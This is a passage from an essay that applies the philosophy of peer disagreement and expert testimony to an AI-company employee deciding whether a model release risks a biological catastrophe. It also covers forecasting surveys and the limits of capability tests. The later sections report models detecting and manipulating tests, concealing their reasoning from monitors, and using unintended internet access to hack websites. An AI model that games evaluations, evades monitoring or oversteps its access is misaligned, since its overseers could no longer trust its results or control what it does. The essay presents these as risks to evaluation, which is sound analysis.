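A steadfast thinker can also argue that the evidence allows more than one reasonable credence. If anything between 0.3 and 0.5 would be a sensible reading of the test, someone at 0.5 need not think that a colleague at 0.3 has made an error, and neither seems obliged to move. This argument is a good reason not to worry about small differences. It gives Daniel and Hanna much less reason to keep their credences, because few bodies of evidence could make both 0.8 and 0.1 sensible. Even if both were sensible, at least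 one would be far from the truth, which matters if a release depends on the estimate.

### Putting the evidence back

Kelly's main objection to the equal weight view is that it gives the original evidence no role once peers learn each other's credences. He imagines two peers whose evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in some hypothesis. Both misread it badly, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They then meet and average their credences to 0.8. On the equal weight view, 0.8 is now reasonable for both, although each was unreasonable before they met. Two engineers who misread the same log, whether from fear or complacency, could likewise make their conclusion reasonable just by comparing and averaging their credences.

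Kelly instead proposes the total evidence view, which holds that people should believe what all their evidence supports, including the original evidence and the opinions they and their peers have formed about it. Someone who read the original evidence correctly should usually change their confidence a little, while someone who misread it should change theirs a lot.

Defenders of equal weight reply, first, that misleading evidence can still justify confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a logician who makes a subtle error in a proof that a capable colleague then checks and approves. The logician may reasonably be confident in the proof even though it fails. The second reply, from Christensen, is that someone can respond properly to a peer's opinion and still end up with an unreasonable belief. Kelly's two peers responded properly to each other's opinions, but they had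 already misread the evidence, and sharing their opinions did not correct that.

Kelly accepts averaging when someone can't see the evidence and knows only that two equally informed people hold credences of, say, 0.2 and 0.8. That person can do no better than 0.5. Ruth is in that situation with the biology, where she has little to go on but other people's opinions. But she can read the crash logs herself, and on the total evidence view, her own reading should still count after she has heard everyone else's.

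Jennifer Lackey's justificationist view gives another reason to treat the two questions differently. In her example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lackey is counting the colleagues who will attend a conference when one of them, Harry, denies that two and two make four. She shouldn't become any less sure, because she was already about as justified as anyone can be, and she knows that she is sober and sincere, which she can't know as well about Harry. The best explanation is that something has gone wrong with him. In the restaurant, neither diner began with such strong justification, so both should become less confident in their answers.

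Christensen's lottery case is a problem for this view. His friend holds one ticket out of a million, so he has excellent grounds for thinking that it lost. The ticket wins if three numbers printed on it add up to the winning number. He adds them and finds that they don't match. She adds them and announces that she has won. If he is sure that she isn't joking, his confidence should fall a long way, however strong his grounds were a minute earlier. How far it should fall depends on how reliable each person's reasoning is, and both have done the same error-prone sum.

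If a colleague denied that the tool had crashed while the error messages were on the screen in front of them, Ruth could safely hold firm. Nobody has grounds nearly that strong for thinking that a model could or couldn't cause mass death, so the justificationist view gives Daniel and Hanna little help on that question.

### Conciliationism applied to itself

Weatherson observes that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Able philosophers reject it, so its defenders apparently should lose confidence in it and might even have to adopt a rival view. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) grants that a view that recommends giving ground on everything can give incoherent advice. He recommends giving ground on many questions, but not on how to respond to disagreement. Some critics find this exemption arbitrary.

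Christensen answers with a principle that almost everyone accepts. Suppose you reach a conclusion after ten minutes of casual thought, then learn that a thousand people, most of them cleverer and better informed, have studied the question at length and independently reached the opposite conclusion. You should give up your conclusion. The principle would also give you reason to abandon the principle itself if a thousand clever people rejected it, but this hardly shows that it is false, because a principle can be true even in circumstances where nobody could reasonably believe it.

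This reply defends the truth of conciliationism better than it justifies anyone's confidence in it. But Ruth doesn't need to know which theory is right, because equal weight, total evidence and justificationism all imply that she should give real weight to both colleagues' views on a question this uncertain.

### Suspending judgement

Under Feldman's version of the equal weight view, a person can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgement, and peers who disagree should suspend judgement. Kelly points out that three attitudes are too few, because none lies halfway between an atheist's disbelief and an agnostic's suspended judgement. With credences, an atheist who gives God's existence a probability of 0.1 and an agnostic who gives it 0.5 can both move to 0.3.

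The difference is especially important for catastrophic risk. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a release will cause a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%. The second expert thinks a catastrophe is 200 times as likely as the first does, but both believe there won't be one. In Feldman's terms, they don't disagree, so there is nothing on which to suspend judgement.

Suspending judgement is also different from holding a credence of 0.5. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and counted five thousand heads has good reason to hold a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will be heads. Someone who suspends judgement may have no particular figure. Christensen mentions that people commonly represent such a state with a range of credences instead of a single one. Ruth could decline to say whether the model has the dangerous capability and let her credence range from Hanna's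 0.1 to Daniel's 0.8. Given her other estimates, the chance of a catastrophe would then lie between 0.5% and 4%.

Expert disagreement doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, though people often do so on the grounds that nobody knows. Ruth's range doesn't include zero. It doesn't include 50% either, and that would be a strange estimate to settle on when no expert has named a figure anywhere near it. Ruth can suspend judgement about the model, but failing to decide about the release has the same effect as approving it, because the model goes out in nine days unless someone at her company acts.

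### Minority views in science

Scientists often hold on to disputed theories for years, and many philosophers of science approve. *The puzzle of scientific disagreement* (Cocchiaro and Trpin, 2025) examines whether this can be rational. Its main example is a public dispute from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic between Johan Giesecke, who advised Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who led the response team at Imperial College. They disagreed about how deadly the virus was and how many lives strict measures would save in the long run, and neither gave way.

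The argument for stubbornness is that it can help the group. If every scientist moved to the average opinion as soon as a dispute arose, a field could settle on a false theory before anyone had tested the alternatives. Historical cases and computer models both suggest that communities do better when some members hold out, even against strong evidence. Joseph Priestley's attachment to phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release, may have helped chemistry in this way even though he was wrong.

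Cocchiaro and Trpin conclude that scientists are under pressure both to conciliate and to hold firm, and that neither demand cancels the other. Holding firm makes more sense when new evidence is on its way and rival lines of research are useful, while conciliating makes more sense when the question is a simple factual one and little more evidence will arrive. They think Giesecke and Ferguson may well have been rational to hold firm. But they also cite studies which found that stricter measures would have greatly reduced the human toll in Sweden, and they warn scientists whose views inform policy to consider the consequences of persisting.

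The group benefits mostly from what the dissenters do. Daniel can rerun the six crashed tasks and design new ones whose answers aren't in any published paper just as well with a credence of 0.45 as with 0.8. If the reruns take a day, he loses little by waiting for the results before revising his credence. If they will take a month, the company has to decide without them, and he has no good reason to give the person deciding a credence of 0.8 that ignores what Hanna said.

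### Two experts, two averages

Ruth still needs a way to combine the figures. Take the two experts at 0.1% and 20% again, and suppose that she has no view of her own and regards them as equally reliable. The obvious method is the plain average:

(0.001 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.1005, or about 10%.

Another method averages the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The calm expert's odds are 0.001/0.999, or 1 to 999, and the worried expert's are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

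√(1/999 × 1/4) ≈ 1/63.

Odds of 1 to 63 are a probability of 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. Both methods give the experts equal weight, but one result is more than six times the other.

This difference is usually hard to see in philosophers' examples. For credences of 0.2 and 0.8, both methods give exactly 0.5. For Daniel and Hanna, the plain average is 0.45 and the odds method gives 0.40, which happens to be the figure Ruth chose. The results differ much more when one probability is very small, as the next table shows for a worried expert who stays at 20%.

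| Calm expert | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 10.05% | 1.6% |
| 0.001% | 10.0% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 10% | 0 |

The plain average barely changes if the calm expert puts the danger at one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a thousand, because the difference is so small in percentage points. The odds method works in multiples, so this difference affects its result as much as a hundredfold change in the worried expert's odds would.

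The plain average is the better choice when the experts hold rival accounts of the facts, one of which is right, and Ruth can't tell which. For example, the worried expert may believe there is a simple way around the company's safeguards, while the calm expert believes there isn't. If they are equally likely to be right, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.001, which is the plain average. Ruth's earlier calculation about a possible flaw in the safety case had the same form, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

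The geometric mean suits experts who share the same picture and differ only in how strongly they think the evidence points one way. Evidence multiplies odds, so it makes sense to measure that kind of disagreement in multiples. The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose a new test result is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Ruth gets 25% if both experts update on the result before she takes the plain average, but 31% if she takes the plain average first and then updates it. With the geometric mean, she gets 6% in either order.

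The bottom row of the table shows its weakness. An expert who says "zero" overrules everyone else, however good the others' reasons are. An expert who says "one in a hundred thousand" has nearly as much influence, and very few people can justify a figure like that for a new technology. Ruth should ask how the calm expert got such a small number before she lets it lower her estimate so much.

Neither method is part of the equal weight view. Elga says that his view doesn't in general mean averaging two people's probabilities. Ruth has to form an opinion about why the experts differ, and the quickest way to do that is to ask them.

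She should also avoid averaging with one person at a time, because the last person she talks to would have the most influence for no good reason. Suppose she starts at 0.4 and splits the difference with Daniel, which takes her to 0.6, and then with Hanna, which takes her to 0.35. If she had talked to Hanna first, she would have finished at 0.525. Averaging all three credences at once gives 0.43, regardless of whom she talked to first.

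### How much can one worried expert justify?

Someone who gives a worried expert's view even a little weight will rarely end up with a negligible estimate of the risk. Suppose Ruth thinks the calm expert is probably right and gives the worried one only 10% weight. The weighted arithmetic average is still 2.1%. At 5% weight it is 1.1%, and even at 1% it is 0.3%, three times the calm expert's 0.1%. To get it down to 0.2%, she would have to be 99.5% sure that the worried expert's account is wrong, and people can seldom justify that much confidence that a competent colleague is mistaken.

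The result depends partly on how the estimates are combined. With a 10% weight on the worried expert, the geometric mean of the odds gives only 0.17%. With equal weights it gives 1.6%, not far below the 2% that Ruth could already reasonably call material. Conciliation also lowers some estimates. The worried expert should come down from 20%, just as Daniel should from 0.8.

An obvious objection is that any alarmed expert could make a belief in danger reasonable just by naming a large enough number. Giving 10% weight to someone who says the risk is 20% yields a 2% risk, but giving the same weight to someone who says 90% yields 9%. An employee who wanted to stop a launch could find such an expert.

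The weight Ruth gives an expert's opinion should depend partly on what the expert says. Elga trusts his weather forecaster when she predicts snow, but if she predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she had lost her mind. Ruth can likewise ask how often people who announce a 90% chance of imminent disaster have turned out to be right. Independence allows this because she would be relying on the general record of such claims, not on her own view of this model. A more extreme figure should usually get less weight, unless the expert has an unusually good record or reason for it.

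Other experts count as well. If ninety-nine equally qualified people put the risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 20%, a plain average of all hundred gives about 0.3%. Ruth can't justify returning to 10% by averaging only the worried expert's estimate with one of the others. The ninety-nine count for less if they all relied on one person's analysis, as Ruth's colleagues might if they are all unworried because of Hanna.

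The evidence also limits how high an estimate a worried expert can justify, at least where Ruth can check it. If he bases his 20% on the crashed tasks and the reruns show that the model fails them anyway, his reason no longer holds and she should give his estimate much less weight. If he can't say what the figure is based on, she has nothing to check and can only judge it by his reputation.

Some worried experts will pass all these tests. Ruth can't reasonably give zero weight to the person at 20% if that person has a good record, has examined the crashed tasks and can explain how the harm would happen, and if the calmer experts have never looked at those tasks. A 2% credence in a catastrophe would then be a fairly cautious response to the disagreement.

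## Which experts should an employee trust?

Ruth can read a crash log, but she can't judge whether the nine published answers that worry Hanna would have taught the model anything about making a weapon. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls someone in her position a novice: a person with no opinion on a specialist question, or too little confidence in it to choose between two specialists who disagree. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a novice's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that someone who lacks an expert's reasons may still have good grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. A novice can look at:

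- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- whether other experts agree with them;
- what third parties think of their expertise, including any formal credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. They are also the scarcest kind for catastrophic risk from AI, so Ruth has to rely more on the other four than a patient choosing a surgeon would.

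### Arguments a novice can follow

Much of what Hanna says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only a specialist can tell whether it is true. But Ruth can compare dates to check Hanna's claim that the papers came out before the company collected the model's training data. She doesn't need to know biology to check Daniel's claim about the crashes either.

Where Ruth can't assess the arguments herself, she can watch how Daniel and Hanna handle each other's objections. If Hanna answers all of Daniel's points and he never answers hers about the papers, Hanna probably knows the subject better. Goldman warns against relying on speed and polish, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have without knowing much. Ruth would learn more from asking Daniel and Hanna to reply to each other in writing than from seeing who does better in a meeting.

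### Ten experts with one source

If nine other biologists agree with Hanna, how much their agreement supports her view depends on how they came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers give a novice no more reason to accept the guru's opinion than the guru alone does.

He states the condition in terms of probability. Suppose expert X believes some claim, and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement is further evidence only if

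P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false).

If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, Y is a "non-discriminating reflector" of X, and a novice who already knows X's opinion learns nothing from Y's. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases.

Agreement among experts can be much stronger evidence when they judge independently. Suppose each of ten experts is twice as likely to call a model dangerous if it is dangerous as if it isn't. If they judge independently and all call it dangerous, their agreement multiplies the odds of danger by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them repeat what the tenth said, it multiplies the odds by only 2. Most real groups fall between these extremes. Suppose that once the first expert has called the model dangerous, each of the others agrees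 90% of the time if it is and 80% of the time if it isn't. Each of the nine then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and all ten together multiply them by about 5.8. Three independent experts who all called the model dangerous would multiply the odds by 8.

Experts' opinions can be linked even if the experts have never talked to each other. Ten professors at different universities who all rely on the same company risk report have only one source. Ten employees of one company work with tests that the same managers chose, and all may gain from the same launch. People who trained in the same small field may have learned to overlook the same possibility.

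Experts can discuss a question and still judge it independently, though. Goldman points out that Y can listen to X's reasons, look for flaws that X never considered, and agree only after failing to find any. A biologist who went through Hanna's nine tasks looking for one that the papers didn't answer gives Ruth much more evidence than a biologist who heard Hanna's summary and agreed.

Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement, since they show that a candidate met the standards of established experts. They are least useful where there are no agreed standards. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone understands the field, but there is no equivalent qualification in foreseeing AI catastrophes. Ruth may learn more from what rivals say about each other. If Daniel says that Hanna is the best judge of biology in the company, that should count for more than praise from Hanna's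 friends.

### Who joins the safety team?

A novice can detect one expert's bias more easily than a whole field's, because the other experts and the people who evaluate them share the field's bias. Selection can produce such a bias even if everyone is honest.

Suppose a thousand engineers have seen the same evidence, and 300 of them are worried by temperament while 700 are not. A third of the worried engineers and 5% of the others move to safety teams, which then have 100 worried members and 35 calm ones, so 74% are worried. Half of the 200 worried engineers in other jobs then resign from the industry, so only 13% of the engineers who remain outside the safety teams are worried. This difference comes entirely from who moved and who resigned, since all thousand engineers started with the same evidence and nobody has changed their mind. A visitor would be wrong to conclude from it that the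 safety teams had discovered something alarming, or that the people who build the models had found nothing to fear.

Surveys have the same problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard with AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Before the event, the audience's median answer was about 50%, while the researchers' was 5%. The questions were worded differently and asked at different times, but people who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most. People who announce their estimates in public are not a random sample either. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three estimates by current and former lab staff of the chance of extinction: more than 10%, about 50%, and 70%, each based on different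 assumptions.

Ruth can partly correct for selection by asking colleagues what they believed before they took their jobs. A safety researcher who was worried before joining and still is may have learned nothing new. If a researcher became more worried or less worried after joining, Ruth can ask what changed their mind.

### Forecasters' records

A novice can check a prediction once the event has happened. In Goldman's example, hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something that others don't. Such a record is also a good answer to Mizrahi, who asks in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* why an expert's judgement should count as evidence at all.

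Nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe in 2100, so researchers have looked at whether people who forecast well in the short run hold any particular view about the long run. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the median estimates for this century. AI experts put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at 12% and extinction at 3%, while superforecasters put them at 2.1% and 0.38%.

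By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

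Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their view of long-run risk. The four AI benchmarks also reflected the same burst of progress, so they count as fewer than four independent tests. The results therefore don't show that the worried side is right, but anyone whose low estimate depended on AI developing slowly should now raise it.

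AI progress was still surprising forecasters in 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert surveyed that spring predicted that by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

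Ruth can check Daniel's and Hanna's records much sooner. She can see whether the model did better on the rerun when Daniel blamed a faulty tool for a low score, and whether the score fell on new questions when Hanna suspected leaked answers.

### The expert panels of 2026

Two large panels published estimates in the summer of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its May and June survey. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

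| Panel | Outcome | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 | 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2050, if AI progress is slow | 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion of losses or comparable harm by 2030 | 21% |

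Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the questions. The same experts gave very different probabilities for disasters that kill 50 people and disasters that kill 800 million. Saeri and colleagues' panel could also count a financial loss with no deaths as catastrophic. Their figure is a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the others are medians. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

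Selection bias probably raised the 21% as well. Saeri and colleagues let people nominate themselves and asked them to rate only risks in their own areas. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 20% completed the survey. The panel disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes are, which is where Ruth would most like guidance.

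She can still use the figure as a rough check on her own estimate. If the 21% is right and the danger comes from fifty releases, all as risky as hers, each carries a risk of about 0.5%, a quarter of her 2%. She might have a good reason to go higher, such as six crashed tasks on a model two points below its threshold. But she should be able to say why this release is several times as dangerous as the average implied by even a worried panel's estimate.

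### Does knowledge make people worry?

One explanation for the disagreement is that calm experts haven't studied the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this with a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship in Cambridge.

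Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always turn off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The clusters overlapped, however. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

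He also asked how well people knew ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced AI systems would pursue similar sub-goals, including self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Another idea was scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

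Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his data support this only weakly. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, just as people who believe in astrology have more reason to learn its terms.

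By a rough calculation, selection could explain the whole correlation Field found, through the ten or so respondents who chose safety as a career. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, while academics and engineers averaged about 3.3. Suppose every safety researcher was among the 21% who knew instrumental convergence, and that knowing it made no difference to anyone else's answer. The correlation would then be about −0.26, slightly stronger than Field's.

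Field also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three of which warned about dangers from technology, and found no significant change in their views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. If someone knows the safety literature, that is a reason to listen to their arguments about control, but it isn't enough to make their estimate right.

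### Present models and future systems

The public argument about AI catastrophe is mostly about what will happen and why. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find where each pair first diverged. On average, 40% of these points were claims about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts and 11% were value judgements. Only 19% were claims about present facts, although such claims made up 39% of what the speakers said.

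Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Koçak and colleagues studied only the reasons guests gave on podcasts, which may not be the reasons they hold their views.

An older study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (March 2024), reached a similar conclusion after 22 participants with opposing views spent months discussing their differences. The concerned group put the risk to humanity by 2100 at 20%, the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and the two groups converged very little. Part of the dispute was about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within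 the next thousand years.

Daniel and Hanna disagree about whether a tool crashed and whether a paper was in the training data. These are questions about a model that already exists, and people at the company can settle them this week. Hanna may be an excellent judge of those nine tasks without having any particular insight into what AI will do in 2040, and a forecaster with a carefully reasoned estimate of 20% for the century may know nothing about laboratory work. Ruth shouldn't treat either of them as an authority on the other's question.

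Her estimate of the chance that somebody misuses the model involves both kinds of question. It depends on what the present model can do and on what people will try to do with it over the next year or two. She needs Daniel and Hanna for the first part and someone who studies terrorism for the second.

### Evidence that only one side has seen

Experts on the same question may also have seen different evidence. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. An outside professor who calls Ruth's model harmless without having seen the test is much like the blindfolded man, so Ruth may discount what he says about its score.

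Ruth can discount an expert's opinion only if her evidence bears on it. If the professor thinks that amateurs fail because they can't keep cultures alive, and that written advice doesn't help with that, her crash logs don't count against his view. He may also have already taken the possibility of a high score into account. The best way to find out is to ask him a hypothetical question that reveals nothing confidential, such as what he would think of a model that solved 28 of 40 tasks when published papers contained the answers to nine. If his estimate rises from 5% to 30%, she can use the 30%. If it stays at 5%, she can't dismiss it on the grounds that he hasn't seen the data. She can't dismiss Hanna's opinion on those grounds either, because Hanna has seen the same results and heard about the crashes.

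Outsiders have their own reason to discount insiders. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Suppose, to simplify, that both groups tested equally good drugs, that the non-profit reports were always right, and that company reports never condemned a good drug. Someone who is initially 62% confident that a drug is good should then become only 65% confident after a favourable company report, but certain that it isn't good after an unfavourable one. In reality, companies may have tested more promising drugs, so the bias was perhaps smaller than these figures suggest.

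By the same reasoning, an employee with shares who says a model is safe gives outsiders little new evidence. Her warning that it is dangerous would give them more, because it may cost her money. Other interests can also affect what people claim. A safety team may get a bigger budget if its fears seem justified, and Goldman notes that whole research communities may exaggerate their findings to attract funding. A company may even want customers to hear that its model is frighteningly capable. Outsiders should therefore ask what an insider stands to gain from a claim, and whether anyone without that interest has examined the evidence. If an external reviewer with no shares in Ruth's company reads the logs and confirms the six crashes, the professor no longer needs to wonder about Ruth's motives for reporting them.

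## What can a capability evaluation show about danger?

Suppose an external reviewer confirms the six crashes, Daniel reruns those tasks, Hanna replaces the nine questions whose answers had been published, and everyone at the company accepts the new score. Ruth would then know how many of the tasks the model can solve. A claim about mass death would require several further inferences, each based on evidence that the test doesn't supply.

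### From a score to a disaster

| Inference | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| From the score to ability at the tasks | Leaked answers raise the score; crashes, refusals and small budgets lower it |
| From the tasks to work in the real world | The tasks leave out materials, equipment and manual skill |
| From ability to usefulness for an attacker | The attacker asks the wrong questions, can't spot wrong answers, or didn't need the help |
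| From usefulness to help received | Safeguards block the help, or fail to |
| From help to harm | Nobody tries, or the attempt fails |

A score can mislead even if the test runs without crashing and its answers haven't leaked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) counted each refusal as zero when scoring models working alone on one set of virology problems. A low score there could mean that a model couldn't do the work or that it refused to, and only inability would stop an attacker who knew how to get round refusals. Leaks are easier to prevent. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which a model predicts experimental results that seven academics have not yet shared publicly, although the test has only 21 results.

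Written tests also leave out most of what makes laboratory work hard, so outscoring virologists on one doesn't make a model, or the person using it, able to do a virologist's job. In one virology test, human experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic treated that score as a threshold for concern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the later Claude 4 models reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 exceeded it, yet Anthropic had released Sonnet 3.7 with its ordinary safeguards.

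People may not get all the help a model can give. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. How useful a model is to attackers also depends on what they could do without it. Anthropic's 2025 tests compared success with what people could achieve using the tools of 2023.

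Safeguards may then block the help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. But a missing safeguard causes harm only if somebody exploits it. After discovering that its filters had been off for contractors, Anthropic used a model to search the affected conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. According to The Next Web, all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

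Whether somebody is trying to cause harm can be hard to tell. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. An employee who sees such a conversation has much stronger evidence about what the model can do than about what the user wants.

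An accident can happen without an attacker, so judging its risk doesn't require inferences about usefulness or intent. The risk depends on which systems the model can reach and whether anyone notices what it does there. In one case Zvi cites, the danger came from the capability test itself. Models in an Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it later conducted a large-scale review of its records.

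Of the three probabilities that Ruth multiplied to get 2%, her colleagues' test bears only on the first.

### Failing to find a capability

Anthropic's 2025 system card distinguishes rule-out tests, which are meant to show that a model falls below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which are meant to show that it has crossed one. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually involve human volunteers, so most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. For two long virology tasks, the company decided in advance that a score below 50% would rule the capability out, a score above 80% would rule it in, and a score in between would require more evidence. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

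A low score rules out a capability only if a model that had the capability would very probably have scored higher. Imagine a thousand models, of which a hundred have a dangerous capability. Testers examine them all. The test gives a clean result for 95% of the models that lack the capability, which is 855 out of 900. But it misses the capability 40% of the time, so 40 of the hundred dangerous models also get a clean result. Of the 895 models with clean results, 40 are dangerous, or about 4.5%. In the form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

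P(capability | clean result) = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.045.

If the test misses the capability only 5% of the time, five dangerous models get a clean result instead of 40, and the probability falls to about 0.6%. The score sheet looks the same in both cases. The starting credence matters as well:

| Credence before the test | After a clean result, if the test misses 40% | After a clean result, if the test misses 5% |
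|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 30% | 5% |

Nobody can directly measure how often evaluations miss a dangerous capability, because nobody has a large set of models known to be dangerous. Employees have to estimate it from how hard the testers tried to draw out the capability. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated capabilities was low.

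Outside reviewers found a similar weakness in the tests of a much newer model. On one design task, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that human participants had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model. The reviewers recommend publishing how the score changes as the model gets more computing power. If the score is still rising when the model reaches its computing limit, the test hasn't found the limit of the model's ability.

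Repeating a test helps only if the second attempt could succeed where the first failed. If two tests each miss a capability 40% of the time, for unrelated reasons, and neither finds it, a 10% credence that the model has the capability would fall to about 2%. If both tests miss it because of the same broken tool, the second adds almost no evidence.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic concedes in its July 2026 policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Testers have looked for signs of this in the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but this written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible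 reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A clean result from a more capable model may therefore deserve less trust than the same result from an older one.

### The Claude Opus 4 trial

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with AI than without it, which a question-and-answer test can't measure directly. The Future of Life Institute compared the biological testing of seven AI companies and listed a human trial for only one, Anthropic.

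In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
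| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, and every participant made at least one critical error. An employee who wanted to call this a pass could have cited Anthropic's own threshold.

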